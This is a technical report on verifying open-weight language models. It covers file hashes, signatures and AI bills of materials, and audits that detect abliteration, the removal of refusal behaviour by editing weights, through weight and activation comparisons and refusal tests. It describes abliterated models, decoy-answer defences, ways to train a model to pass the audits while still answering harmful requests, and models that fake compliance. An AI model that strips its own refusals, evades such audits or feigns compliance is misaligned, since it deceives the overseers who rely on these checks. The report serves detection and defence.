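Different hashes show only that two files are not identical. The malicious program that HiddenLayer found in the fake OpenAI repository did nearly the same thing as the one in the other six repositories, but had a different hash. Two model files can likewise have different hashes because somebody abliterated one of them or just corrected a word in its description.

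Every repack gives the file a different hash from the original. Quantization rounds the weights, which changes the bytes. If the available values are 0.05 apart, for instance, 0.1372 and 0.1461 both become 0.15. Conversion to GGUF also changes the layout of the file. Bin Adil and Aamir note that, for models in the Llama family, the converter also rearranges rows in some of the attention matrices. Even a conversion at full precision would therefore have a different hash.

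An investigator can sometimes repeat the conversion. If converting the vendor's ModelX with the same program, version and settings produces a file with the same hash as the repack, the repack is a plain copy of ModelX. The hashes may differ only because of a different program version or added metadata, and uploaders often leave out these details, so this test is more useful for confirming a suspected match than for ruling one out.

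### What a signature adds

A hash identifies a file's bytes but not who vouches for them. To sign a model, its publisher creates a pair of linked keys, keeps one private and makes the other public. The publisher then uses the private key to sign a list of the files' hashes. Anyone with the public key can confirm that the holder of the private key signed the list and that it hasn't changed since.

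A digital signature protects users if someone takes over the publisher's account. The intruder could replace the files and the displayed hashes but could not produce a valid signature without the private key. Users still need a reliable way to learn which public key belongs to the publisher, because an intruder could also replace a key that appears only on the model's page.

The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body, supports a standard for this called OpenSSF Model Signing. The signer's software hashes every file in the model and signs the list of hashes, so one signature covers the weights, configuration and tokenizer. Signers can use their own keys or certificates, or they can use Sigstore, a service that links a signature to an online identity, such as an email address, and records it in a public log.

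The uploader of "ModelX-abliterated" can also sign the file. A valid signature would show that the file came from that uploader, but not that the abliteration worked or that ModelX was the parent. A vendor's signature also doesn't show how the vendor trained ModelX. If the vendor made one version with a defence and one without, it could validly sign both.

Researchers have proposed cryptographic proofs that would let a developer show it followed a certain training procedure without revealing its data. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* describes such proofs as too computationally demanding at present for models with billions of parameters. Current research concentrates on simple properties, such as whether the training data included a particular item. Showing that a model will keep refusing after abliteration would be much harder.

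### Bills of materials

An AI bill of materials (AIBOM) is a machine-readable inventory of a model's components and origins. It can list the parent model, training data, licence, known limitations and file hashes. CycloneDX and SPDX, two established formats for software inventories, have also begun to cover AI models.

Most models on Hugging Face have too little documentation for a useful inventory. In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face Models*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) generated AI bills of materials for 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads each and scored their completeness out of 100, using a tool from the security organisation OWASP. The average score was 54.3, and no model scored above 68.7.

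Even those scores overstate how complete the inventories are, because 20 of the 100 points are for basic structural fields, such as the inventory's own serial number, and every inventory had all of them. The fields that describe the model's training, limitations and risks were only 19.5% complete on average. About 39% of the inventories named a dataset.

The OWASP tool builds its inventory, the AIBOM, from the model's repository, so it can copy the uploader's mistakes, such as a wrong parent model on the card, into a more official-looking document. Completeness scores don't detect these mistakes because they only measure whether each field has an entry.

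An inventory is more convincing if software creates it during training. Erfan and colleagues describe AIBoMGen, a system that records the datasets, computing environment and file hashes during training and then signs the record. Other systems use secure hardware to make such records harder to fake. These records could show that a vendor ran a defence's training program, but an investigator would still need to test whether the defence worked.

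### Three names

The three invented names below show how little you can learn from a repository name. Assume that vendor/ModelX is the official release and that other accounts uploaded these three.

| Name | What the name alone establishes | Most likely state |
|---|---|---|
| mirror/ModelX | Someone chose the vendor's name for the file | Undefended release |
| converter/ModelX-abliterated-GGUF | Someone claims that the model has been abliterated and converted | Abliterated rebuild |
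| lab/ModelX-DDO | Someone claims to have applied the DDO defence | Defended release |

Each name could still go with any of the four states, because the uploader may be mistaken or dishonest. The last column shows what is common now, and further checks can change it.

The account "mirror" may have copied ModelX faithfully, or it may have abliterated the model and kept the old name. If the weights have the same hashes as the official release, the copy is faithful and only the two unedited states remain possible. Which of them applies depends on what the vendor did before publication. If the hashes differ, all four states remain possible, and the model could also be an ordinary fine-tune that fits none of them.

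If a file is named "ModelX-abliterated-GGUF", the investigator can confirm the format by opening it, but whether the model was abliterated is harder to check. If the edit succeeded, the file is either an abliterated rebuild or an attacked defended model, depending on the parent model. If nobody made the edit, it is a repack of an undefended or defended release. The official hashes won't help unless the vendor also published a GGUF version.

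"Abliterated" reports an edit that someone claims to have made to ModelX and contains no information about what the vendor did earlier. The uploader may not know whether ModelX had a defence and would probably use the same word either way. The effect of the name on the odds of a defended parent is

odds after reading the name = odds before × P(name if defended) / P(name if undefended)

Suppose 1 in 200 abliterated models has a defended parent. If uploaders use the word equally often whether or not the parent is defended, the fraction on the right is 1, and the name doesn't change the 1 in 200 chance that a model has a defended parent.

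Uploaders who test their work might discard a file that still refuses, so fewer models with a refusal-preserving defence would be published as "abliterated". If only a fifth of those models were published that way, the chance would fall to about 1 in 1,000. A model that gives decoy answers would pass the same test because it no longer refuses. The name may therefore be weak evidence against a refusal-preserving defence, but it is no evidence against decoy answers.

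The name "ModelX-DDO" is more specific, but its reliability depends on who chose it. The claim would be credible if the account belonged to the researchers who developed DDO. A stranger may have run the public code badly, or abliterated the defended model and left the name unchanged. Abbreviations can also be ambiguous, as in "ModelX-TAR", which could refer to the TAR defence or the .tar archive format. If the original vendor/ModelX is undefended and still public, as in the published experiments, the name lab/ModelX-DDO is also no guide to other files that descend from the original.

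### What hosts require

Hugging Face's Content Policy makes "Restricted Content" subject to immediate action, according to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms. The company may also moderate other content as machine learning develops. Possible measures include lowering a model's ranking and removing or disabling access to it.

Thousands of models labelled "abliterated" remain on Hugging Face, so an investigator can't assume that a model still on the site has its refusals intact. Hugging Face's model card guidelines include a "not for all audiences" tag, according to ConductAtlas. Judging by its name, the tag concerns who should see the content, so it would not show whether someone had edited the weights or whether the parent model had a defence.

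Rules also depend on enforcement. *Hugging Face AI Models Used for Generating Non-Consensual Deepfake Nudes* (2026), an automatically written entry in the OECD's incident monitor, summarises an investigation by AI Forensics. The group tested nine image-editing tools on Hugging Face, and seven produced fake nude images without any need to bypass safeguards. The host faces a similar problem with language models if uploaders don't describe them accurately.

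Requiring uploaders to label abliterated models would help investigators if uploaders complied. But removing models because of the label would give uploaders a reason to drop the word "abliterated". If they did, investigators would lose one of the few clues they now get from the name.

### What a publisher would have to sign

A publisher that wanted others to recognise a defended release would have to provide more than a signature on the files. At a minimum, it would need to publish a signed statement with the following information:

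- the SHA-256 hash of every file in the release, including any official GGUF or lower-precision versions
- the name and version of the defence, and whether it is meant to preserve refusal or to produce wrong answers
- for decoy answers, the subjects on which an altered copy may be wrong
- whether any undefended version of the same model is public, and if so, its hashes

The signature should cover the hashes and the description together. Otherwise, someone could attach a genuine description of the defence to a different model. The publisher should post its public key on its own website, so that users don't have to rely on the hosting site for both the model and the key. An AI bill of materials (AIBOM) could hold the signed statement in a form that software can read.

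The statement would still be the publisher's word. A publisher might falsely claim to use decoy answers, hoping the claim alone would discourage attackers. It might also be wrong about how well the defence works, as the failure on Qwen3.5-9B shows. Test results for the exact files the statement covers, preferably from an outside laboratory, would make it more credible.

The publisher's signature can't cover other people's repacks. Redistributors could sign their own statements, giving the hash of the file they started with, the conversion they made and the hash of the result. If the person who abliterated ModelX did the same, an investigator could follow the signed hashes from the repack back to the vendor's statement, as long as no statement in between was missing.

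A watermark, a hidden mark in the weights or the output, might survive where a signature does not. However, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* reports that common changes such as quantization and merging can make current watermarks undetectable. Without a complete chain of signed statements, the owner of a repack would have to establish that it came from ModelX by other means, usually by comparing the weights, before the vendor's statement could help.

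## Comparing weights and activations with a trusted reference

An investigator who has "ModelX-abliterated" and a trusted copy of ModelX can compare their weights and activations. Subtracting one set of weights from the other shows what changed. Running both models on the same prompts shows whether the activations of "ModelX-abliterated" still differ between harmful and harmless requests. Hurtado built an audit for abliteration that combines one measure of each kind.

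### The change in the weights

Any matrix can be split into rank-one pieces. Its singular values, σ₁, σ₂ and so on, are the sizes of those pieces, from largest to smallest. Hurtado's weight measure, E₁, is the rank-one share mentioned earlier:

E₁ = σ₁² / (σ₁² + σ₂² + σ₃² + …)

The audit calculates E₁ for the attention and neuron output matrices in the middle third of the layers, then takes the average.

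For example, suppose W has rows (3, 1) and (1, 2), and the refusal direction r is (1, 0). Then rᵀW is (3, 1), and abliteration changes the rows of W to (0, 0) and (1, 2). The weight difference has rows (3, 1) and (0, 0). Its singular values are √10 and 0, so E₁ is 10/(10 + 0), or 1. If the difference had singular values 2 and 1, E₁ would be 4/(4 + 1), or 0.8.

Suppose someone strengthens refusal by adding r(rᵀW) instead of subtracting it. The new matrix has rows (6, 2) and (1, 2), and the weight difference has rows (−3, −1) and (0, 0). Reversing a matrix's sign doesn't change its singular values, so E₁ is still 1. Hurtado found the same in a real model. Training an abliterated model on extended refusals raised its refusal rate to 100%, compared with 12% without that training, but E₁ was still 1.0.

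E₁ builds on WeightWatch, a method that Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) introduced in *Watch the Weights* to find out what a model learned during fine-tuning without seeing the training data. For each matrix, WeightWatch subtracts the base model's weights from the fine-tuned model's, takes the 20 strongest output directions of the difference, and records how strongly ordinary text activates them. It then flags any input whose activations fall outside that range. On models with hidden trigger phrases, it flagged 93 to 100% of the replies that used a trigger, with false alarms on fewer than 1% of ordinary inputs. When Zhong and Raghunathan analysed a model's weights without subtracting a base model, detection ranged from perfect on some models to almost random on others.

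For a clean abliteration, the strongest output direction is the refusal direction, but its sign is arbitrary. A rank-one piece is a column of numbers multiplied by a row, and reversing the signs of both gives the same piece. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) therefore translates each of the strongest directions into tokens with both signs.

To find out whether an edit removed or strengthened refusal, an investigator has to go back to the matrices. In the example, the component along r is (3, 1) in the reference, (0, 0) after abliteration and (6, 2) after strengthening. Hurtado tested a score based on this idea. For a direction v, a reference matrix W and a candidate matrix C, it is

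deficit = 1 − (vᵀC · vᵀW) / (vᵀW · vᵀW)

The deficit is 1 if the component is gone and 0 if it is unchanged. If the component grows from 10 to 20, the deficit is 1 − 20/10, or −1, which Hurtado counts as 0. The score works only if the investigator has chosen the right directions, and it was less accurate overall than the combined audit described below.

### The change in the activations

Hurtado's second measure is the activation gap. The audit first estimates a refusal direction for each middle layer of the reference, using 500 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts. The prompts in a pair share a topic and an opening verb, so that the direction reflects refusal rather than subject matter. The gap is how much further the harmful prompts lie along that direction, on average, than the harmless ones. The audit then calculates

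ρ = gap in the candidate / gap in the reference

If the gap is 8 in the reference and 0.8 in the candidate, ρ is 0.1. A value near 1 suggests that the refusal signal is intact, and a value near 0 suggests that it is gone. Dividing by the reference's gap allows the same threshold to be used for model families whose activations differ in scale.

Unlike E₁, the gap distinguishes removing refusal from strengthening it. But it covers only one direction per layer, so it missed some models from which Heretic had removed several directions. It also missed some reasoning models, because refusal can be determined while the model writes out its reasoning, after the audit has measured the gap. In both cases the weight difference still had low rank, so E₁ stayed high.

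E₁ can also be high when refusal is intact. When Hurtado removed a direction at right angles to one model's refusal direction, E₁ was 1.0, but ρ stayed at 0.99 and the model gave no unsafe answers. Removing the refusal direction itself lowered ρ to about 0 and made 75% of the answers unsafe.

*Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (Messenger, 2026) describes another activation test, a scanner called AMS that was developed at Google Cloud. Its first tier needs no reference and measures how many standard deviations separate a model's activations on harmful and harmless prompts. More than 3.5 is a pass, and less than 2 suggests that the model has no safety training. The second tier compares the direction between the two groups of activations with a stored baseline for the model the file is supposed to be. To pass, the cosine similarity must be above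 0.8 and the separation must differ from the baseline by less than 20%. The investigator needs only the baseline, which is about 50 kilobytes, rather than the full parent model.

Messenger tested the first tier on 14 models, each time leaving the tested model out when setting the thresholds. It classified 10 correctly. One of the four errors was an official Mistral chat model that scored only 1.39 and complied with 95% of harmful prompts, so a low score doesn't prove that anyone edited the file. An abliterated Gemma 2 model passed with 4.54, close to the official version's 4.66, yet it complied with every harmful prompt. A retrained Llama model passed both tiers and complied with 97% of harmful prompts.

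Messenger reports that the second tier catches the abliterated Gemma 2 model, but the evidence is mixed. At the official model's best layer, the cosine similarity was 0.83 and the separation had changed by about 15%, both within the limits. The similarity fell below 0.8 only at other layers. Hurtado also tested AMS on model families left out of the calibration. The first tier detected 35% of the abliterated models and the second tier detected 42%, while the activation gap detected 83%.

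### The combined score

Hurtado's audit puts ρ and E₁ on a common scale and adds them:

s = z(−ρ) + z(E₁)

z is the number of standard deviations by which a value exceeds the average for a comparison group. The minus sign is there because a low ρ is suspicious. Suppose the group averages 0.6 on both measures, with standard deviations of 0.4 for ρ and 0.3 for E₁. A candidate with ρ = 0.2 and E₁ = 0.9 is one standard deviation below the average on ρ and one above it on E₁, so it scores 2.

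Hurtado listed 273 public checkpoints from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, including Qwen models distilled from DeepSeek, but had enough computing power to fully process only 71. Of these, 57 gave unsafe answers and served as the abliterated group, although the selection rule also admitted models uncensored by fine-tuning. Hurtado left out the other 14, which still refused, so the results don't show how the audit treats a failed abliteration. A separate benign group had 37 models, mostly ordinary fine-tunes and merges.

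The combined score had an AUROC of 0.95, meaning that a randomly chosen abliterated model would outscore a randomly chosen benign one 95% of the time. E₁ alone reached 0.90 and the activation gap 0.84. At the chosen threshold, the audit detected 53 of the 57 abliterated models, a detection rate of 0.93. It wrongly flagged 5 of the 37 benign models, a false-alarm rate of 0.14. Two of the five were among the nine merges.

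Hurtado also set the threshold on all families but one and tested it on the family left out. Balanced accuracy, the average of the share of abliterated models and the share of benign models classified correctly, was 0.89. The deficit-based score reached 0.82.

### How often a flag is right

A detection rate of 0.93 does not mean that 93% of flagged files are abliterated. That share also depends on how common abliterated models are among the files checked. If p is the proportion that are abliterated, the chance that a flag is right is

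0.93p / (0.93p + 0.14(1 − p))

The table applies this to 1,000 candidates.

| Abliterated models among the 1,000 | Correct flags | False flags | Chance that a flag is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 465 | 70 | 87% |
| 100 | 93 | 126 | 42% |
| 10 | 9 | 139 | 6% |

If a hosting site scanned every upload, the share of abliterated files might be close to that in the bottom row, and most of its flags would be wrong. If an investigator checks only files named "abliterated", the share is probably at least as high as in the top row. A passing result is more reliable when abliteration is rare. In the middle row, only 7 of the 781 unflagged files would be abliterated.

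The false-alarm rate is uncertain because it was estimated from only 37 models. In the test on model families left out of the calibration, it was 0.11, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.03 to 0.22. If a tenth of the candidates are abliterated and the detection rate is 0.90, as in that test, the chance that a flagged model is abliterated could be anywhere from about 31% to 77%.

The benign group also contained no models hardened against abliteration, so false alarms could become more common if such models spread. For example, comparing an INSEP release with its undefended original would probably give a low ρ even though the release still refused, because INSEP shrinks the gap that ρ measures.

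### Dependence on the reference

The audit fails if the reference is not genuine. Hurtado compared two abliterated models with other abliterated copies of the same parent, and both passed, with ρ at 0.69 and 0.73. Comparing a file with itself gives a weight difference of zero and a ρ of exactly 1. Hurtado therefore recommends checking the reference against the publisher's signed hash, and also suggests running a refusal audit on it, though this extra check is untested. An honest mistake, such as using the pretrained model instead of the chat model, does less damage.

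Someone who controls the weights and knows how the audit works can also train a model to pass it and still answer harmful requests. Edits that remove refusals in only one subject have passed earlier checks, though *Cleave* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, November 2026) introduced an audit with full recall on 44 public checkpoints.

### What community builds look like

A model file stores its weights in named blocks called tensors, and most of the large ones are single matrices. Comparing tensors one at a time shows where an edit was made, which an average such as E₁ hides. Abliterlitics' *Gemma 4 12B Unified* makes this comparison for ten abliterated builds of one Google model and two builds made with adapters.

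The ten abliterated builds changed between 12 and 620 of the model's 666 tensors. In five of them, a single rank-one component accounted for, on average, more than 96% of the change in an edited tensor. In the others, this share ranged from 19% to 94%, so a low share does not rule out abliteration. The number of changed tensors also poorly predicted how many refusals an edit removed.

The build with 12 changed tensors also shows a practical problem with E₁, which is that the formula gives 0/0 for an unchanged matrix. The build's edits are in six of the model's 48 layers. Hurtado's middle band would cover 18 layers, or 36 matrices, and 24 of those would be unchanged. The average would be close to 1 if these were left out and about 0.33 if they were counted as zero. An investigator should therefore report each matrix's score as well as the average.

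The list of changed tensors can suggest which method a producer used. Abliterlitics' *Gemma 4 E4B* compares 23 builds of a smaller model. Three builds changed only the attention output matrices, ten changed those and the neuron output matrices, and one changed no attention matrices. Four others changed the same 294 tensors across every layer, which is a sign of full fine-tuning.

The list of changed tensors doesn't show how strong the edit is. Two of the builds changed the same 381 tensors, but the average edit was 7.5 times larger in one than in the other. The build with the smaller edits was presented as having an uncensored lineage, yet it complied with 123 of 400 harmful requests, exactly as many as Google's official model, even though more than half of its tensors had changed.

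File size is even less informative. One of the 12B builds was nearly 2 gigabytes larger than the official model because it stored the same matrix twice. Seven of the E4B builds lacked some tensors, which Abliterlitics restored from the official model.

Tensor comparisons can also show that two uploads have a common source. The edits in the ten abliterated 12B builds were almost at right angles to one another, even though all ten producers were trying to remove refusal from the same model. If the edits in two files match closely, one was probably copied from the other, or both from a third. Among the E4B builds, two with different names had identical weights, and one producer credited the other. The edits in another pair had a cosine similarity of 0.99999 across 345 tensors, and neither producer credited the other.

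### The effect of reduced precision

Repacks are harder to compare because the conversion usually rounds nearly every weight. Suppose an edit is 2% as large as the matrix it changes, which is typical of the 12B builds, and conversion to 4 bits adds random errors amounting to 8%. If the errors are unrelated to the edit, their squares add, and E₁ falls from 1 to about

0.02² / (0.02² + 0.08²) = 0.06

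If the rounding errors came to only 0.5%, as they might at a higher precision, E₁ would be about 0.94.

The edit may still be visible when E₁ is low, because rounding errors spread over thousands of singular values. In a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix of random noise, the largest singular value is about 1/32 of the noise's total size. In the 4-bit example, this value is 0.25% of the size of the original matrix, while the edit is 2%. The investigator can therefore look for a first singular value that is much larger than the second. Real rounding errors are not perfectly random, so the contrast may be smaller.

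Even 16-bit rounding can hide a very small edit. The two adapter builds of Gemma 4 12B were meant to change the weights by about 0.05% and 0.09%, roughly a tenth of the step between neighbouring 16-bit values. When the producer merged the adapters into the model, most weights rounded back to their original values, and a few jumped a whole step. The resulting differences were mostly full-rank noise, though the two strongest directions together accounted for 63% of the difference in one build and 77% in the other. Abliterlitics concludes that the merged files should behave almost like the official model, so a description of the adapter's effects may not apply to the merged file.

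Activation measurements seem less affected by quantization. Messenger found that the separation in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fell only 4.4%, from 5.67 to 5.42 standard deviations, when the model was quantized to 4 bits. This was the largest change across the three kinds of prompt tested, but the evidence comes from one model. Hurtado's benign group contained no quantized files, so the false-alarm rate for quantized repacks is unknown.

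An investigator who knows how a redistributor made a repack can avoid much of this problem by converting the official ModelX the same way. If the converter handles each tensor separately, only the edited tensors should differ between the two versions.

### Finding the parent of an unlabelled file

All of these comparisons require a known reference model, and many repacks don't list one. Exact tensor matches are the strongest evidence of which model a repack came from. Six of the ten abliterated 12B builds changed fewer than 10% of the tensors, which left hundreds identical to Google's. Separately trained models would not share hundreds of large matrices by chance.

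Rounding and full fine-tuning eliminate exact matches. The investigator can then measure which possible parent's weights are closest to the file's. A tool for this, such as Bin Adil and Aamir's modelDNA, must also undo the GGUF converter's layout changes, or the same matrix will look different.

The distance between two files doesn't show which came first, because it is the same in both directions. Abliteration removes a direction from a weight matrix, so if one of two matrices has almost nothing along the direction in which they differ, it is probably the edited one. This clue is weaker if the producer removed only part of the refusal component.

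Other methods use activations, including two from 2026 that Hurtado cites. Xu and Sheng track a model's provenance through its refusal vectors, and Coslett treats abliteration as a departure from a fingerprint of the model's activations. A fingerprint based on refusal is weakened by abliteration, which alters the signal it depends on. In Messenger's tests, an abliterated Llama 3.1 had a cosine similarity of 0.55 with its parent, while a Dolphin model without the official chat training scored 0.38 against the nearest official chat model. With scores that close, an edited copy would be hard to tell from a more distantly related model.

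Investigators can also compare patterns in the models' answers, which may be their only option with a hosted service. Messenger describes this comparison as slow and easy to evade.

Each of these methods finds the closest relative among the models an investigator already has. None can identify a parent that nobody has published.

### Why the audit does not reveal a defence

Suppose the publisher of ModelX defended it before release, and in the two-by-two example the defence changed the second row of the original matrix from (1, 2) to (1, 4). Abliterating this defended matrix gives rows (0, 0) and (1, 4). The table compares the possible pairs.

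| Reference | Candidate | Rows of the weight difference | E₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended release | Abliterated rebuild | (3, 1) and (0, 0) | 1 |
| Defended release | Attacked defended model | (3, 1) and (0, 0) | 1 |
| Undefended original | Defended release | (0, 0) and (0, −2) | 1 |
| Undefended original | Attacked defended model | (3, 1) and (0, −2) | 0.76 |

The first two differences are identical because the defence is in both the defended release and its abliterated copy, so it cancels out. In a real model, the defence might also shift the refusal direction, but both differences would still have rank one.

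The activation gap doesn't help with decoy answers either, because ρ should fall towards 0 whether or not the parent was defended. A positive audit result is therefore evidence of the edit, but it doesn't show whether the parent was defended.

Hurtado's audit could wrongly suggest that an abliterated DDO model has lost its refusal behavior, because it estimates the refusal direction from the same difference in activations that DDO is designed to distort. If abliteration removed mostly the decoy direction, the audit would probably find a high E₁ and a low ρ, as it would for a model that no longer refuses, but the model might still refuse. This is a prediction from how the two methods work, since Hurtado did not test such a model.

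An investigator needs the undefended original to find a defence by subtraction, but the publisher of a release with decoy answers has to keep that original private. Even with the original, the investigator can't identify a defence from E₁, because the third pair in the table scores 1 without any abliteration. The investigator would have to examine which matrices changed and what the changes do.

The pretrained version of ModelX, if the publisher released one, is a poor substitute for a trusted reference. In Hurtado's test, abliteration stood out against the changes from instruction tuning because it was a single strong rank-one change. A defence spread over 32 weaker directions would probably be much harder to distinguish from those changes.

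Comparison works better for defences researchers have added to public models, such as the six hardened copies of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. An investigator with an abliterated Llama 3 file can subtract it from Meta's original and from each hardened copy. A hardened copy is very likely the parent if its difference from the file is a clean rank-one edit and the other differences are larger and more complicated.

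Activations might reveal decoy answers even without the original model for comparison. Russinovich trained a classifier to spot flawed answers from the activations of the defended Qwen3-14B after an attack. Its AUROC was 0.97, compared with at most 0.66 for the undefended model. An unusually clear separation between flawed and other answers could therefore be a sign of decoy training, but this result comes from only one model.

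## Testing behaviour, and what it cannot show

Comparing weights can show that someone edited a file, but it gives only indirect evidence of whether the model still refuses. A refusal test is more direct because the investigator sends the model harmful requests and counts how many it declines. The count is much easier to interpret if the investigator also tests the official parent on the same requests under the same conditions.

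### Choosing the requests

The harmful requests should come from several categories, because unmodified models refuse some kinds far more often than others. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 16 unmodified models on 200 harmful prompts. The models withheld what the user wanted in 95% of cases involving violent crime, but in only 47% of requests for specialised advice, such as medical or legal.

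Even unmodified models rarely refuse requests in some subjects. Quan, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *A Blind Spot in Alignment*, found that 20 of 32 unmodified models refused fewer than 5% of requests in one specialised area of biology. A test confined to that area would make most of these official releases look abliterated. Testing only one other area could also mislead, because it could miss a copy modified to stop refusing only in certain subjects.

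Requests for copyrighted text are also a poor choice, because a model's response to the same request often varies between runs. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful prompts to four models, 20 times each with different random seeds and settings. Responses were inconsistent for 89% of the copyright prompts and for none of the 15 prompts about self-harm.

The test also needs ordinary requests as controls. Without them, a model that produces no usable answers, perhaps because the download is damaged, could be mistaken for a very cautious one. Some controls should be harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process. A model that refuses many of these may have a defence like DeepRefusal, but some undefended models also refuse them.

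### Keeping the settings fixed

Many recent models can write out their reasoning before they answer, and users can often switch this off. *SafeRBench* (2025) compared the two modes in Qwen3 models of different sizes. Reasoning made the smallest and largest models riskier, but made mid-sized models refuse more. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) also found no consistent benefit from reasoning, and reported that a model's activations at the start of its reasoning largely predicted whether it would refuse. An investigator therefore can't assume that reasoning raises or lowers the refusal rate, and should test the candidate and the parent in the same mode.

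The chat template, which turns a conversation into the text the model receives, can also differ between copies. Fafuła (2026), in *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, found that huihui-ai's abliterated Gemma 4 came with an older template than Google's release. The older template garbled the system prompt, leaving brackets and formatting codes in the text, so Fafuła discarded the results and repeated the whole run with Google's template. To learn about the weights, an investigator should use the parent's template for both models and check that both receive identical text. An investigator who wants to know what users of the download will experience should instead test it with the template and system prompt it came with.

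Models choose their words partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Across Larsen's four models, 18% to 28% of prompts got different verdicts in different runs. For Llama 3.1 8B, the verdict on a single reply matched the majority verdict 98.7% of the time at temperature 0 but 90.3% at temperature 1. Larsen recommends one reply per prompt at temperature 0, three at low temperatures and more at higher ones. With a limited budget, testing more prompts at temperature 0 is usually better than repeating a few.

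### Deciding what counts as a refusal

Searching each reply for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot" is the least compute-intensive way to detect refusals. Quan and colleagues tested a list of 31 phrases against human labels for 200 replies from 32 models, and it missed 41 of the 94 refusals. GPT-4o's judgements of the same replies matched the human labels 94% of the time. The gap between phrase matching and a model judge was smaller when Joad and colleagues labelled replies to 450 prompts, some unsafe and some that only resembled unsafe ones. Phrase matching matched the human labels on 90.0% of the replies, and WildGuard, a model trained to classify refusals, did so on 96.3%.

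Lists of refusal phrases also go out of date. Li and colleagues found that OpenAI and Anthropic models from early 2024 apologised in more than 90% of their refusals, while those from early 2026 did so in at most 4%. Missed refusals make a model look more compliant than it is. If a release refuses 80 of 100 requests and the list misses 44% of those refusals, the test will count only about 45. The investigator might then conclude that someone had partly abliterated an untouched file. Lin and colleagues' compliance figures, which also rely on stock phrases, may be too high for the same reason.

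A language model makes a better judge if it has written rules for doubtful cases. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) counts a reply as a refusal if it is vague and has no substance, or if it stays on the subject but leaves out the usable details. It counts a request for missing information as ambiguous. Larsen instead has a separate "partial" label for limited answers, which keeps doubtful cases visible.

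Ready-made classifiers need checking too, because *Measuring What Matters* (2025) warns that their generic training data may not match how a particular application refuses. *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (2026) describes using panels of judges from different companies to make verdicts more reliable. A verdict might require three votes out of five, for example. Studies that use such panels also report how often the judges agree.

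The test only needs to record whether the model refuses, not whether its answers would work, so it need not collect hazardous detail. The investigator can take prompts from an existing benchmark, avoid follow-up questions, cut replies short and keep only the labels. Li and colleagues found that only about 3% of refusals began with an explanation before the refusal itself, so the opening of a reply is usually enough to classify it. But reasoning models may deliberate at length first, and models with Abu Shairah and colleagues' extended-refusal defence describe the topic neutrally before they decline. A limit of one or two sentences would count those refusals as compliance.

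### How much a small test can show

Suppose a model refuses none of 20 harmful requests. Its true refusal rate could still be well above zero. The Wilson interval, a standard way of estimating the uncertainty of a percentage, gives an upper limit. When there are no refusals in n requests, the 95% interval runs from zero to

3.84 / (n + 3.84)

For 20 requests this is 3.84/23.84, or 16%. A model that refuses 16% of such requests would answer 20 in a row about 3% of the time, since 0.84²⁰ is about 0.03.

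| Requests, none refused | Upper limit on the true refusal rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 16% |
| 50 | 7% |
| 100 | 4% |
| 200 | 2% |

The same limits apply in reverse. A model that refuses all 20 requests might still comply with up to 16% of similar ones.

The limits hold only for the kind of request in the test, and only if the requests are reasonably independent. Twenty rewordings of one question provide little more information than a single question. With 100 requests split equally among five categories, the limit is 4% overall but 16% within each category, so a test meant to find selective edits needs many requests per category.

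Large differences show up even in small tests. If the parent refuses 45 of 50 requests and the candidate refuses 5, the intervals are roughly 79 to 96% and 4 to 21%, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. The judge's mistakes add to the sampling uncertainty. Li and colleagues' judge, GPT-5.5, correctly labelled 95 of 100 replies as full, partial or no compliance. With an error rate like that, a model that never refuses could appear to refuse several times in 100 requests, so a person should read the few replies that decide the result.

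### What each result leaves open

Even a large and careful test measures only how the model behaves. Several histories can produce the same behaviour.

| Result | What could explain it | What could narrow it down |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses about as often as the parent | Undefended release; defended release; failed abliteration; copy edited only in subjects the test left out | File hashes; weight comparison; more categories |
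| Complies with nearly everything | Abliterated rebuild; uncensoring fine-tune; attacked defended model; pretrained model with no refusal training | Weight comparison; the publisher's account of the parent |
| Refuses much less than the parent, but still often | Partial edit; attacked defended model that kept some refusals; different system prompt | Repeat the test with the same template and no system prompt |
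| Refuses harmful and ordinary requests alike | Defence that causes needless refusals; damaged file; wrong template | Repeat the test with a fresh download and the parent's template |

Without the parent's results, a moderate refusal rate means very little, because even the unmodified models in Sokhansanj's test complied with some unsafe requests.

### Why wrong answers do not prove a decoy

Mistakes in a model's answers after it complies do not show that the publisher trained it to give decoys. Russinovich's undefended models also made serious mistakes, and some models fake compliance without any such training. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* found that neither a model's general tendency to lie nor whether reasoning was switched on explained the faking.

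Abliteration itself can also make answers worse. Huihui-ai's abliterated Qwen3.5-27B, downloaded about 216,000 times, scored 83.8% on MMLU, compared with 84.4% for the official model, a difference small enough to be noise. Scores fell further on two multiple-choice versions of TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions, from 40.3% to 34.5% and from 58.3% to 51.4%. Huihui-ai describes its method as crude, so a more careful edit might do less damage. Someone who tested the model only on misconceptions could easily mistake this decline for deliberate falsehood.

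The edit can affect decisions unrelated to refusal. Fafuła had four models play the research director of an investment fund and predict whether a share would rise or fall over the next week. Each model made five predictions per week for each of 60 companies on the Warsaw Stock Exchange over 18 weeks, giving 5,400 decisions per model and 21,600 in total.

The test compared two official releases with huihui-ai's abliterated copies of them. Within each pair, both models received the same analysts' briefs and instructions and ran on the same software at the same precision. The abliterated Gemma 4 predicted a rise more often than the official one, by 12.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.5 to 16.0). For Qwen3, the difference was 7.4 points (5.0 to 9.7).

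The official models never refused to make a prediction, so the change can't come from answers they had previously withheld. A rising market doesn't explain it either, because both models in a pair saw the same evidence and the gap also appeared in weeks when the market fell. The abliterated models did not become better investors or consistently more confident. On a scale from 0 to 1, stated confidence rose by 0.109 in Qwen3 and fell by 0.008 in Gemma 4.

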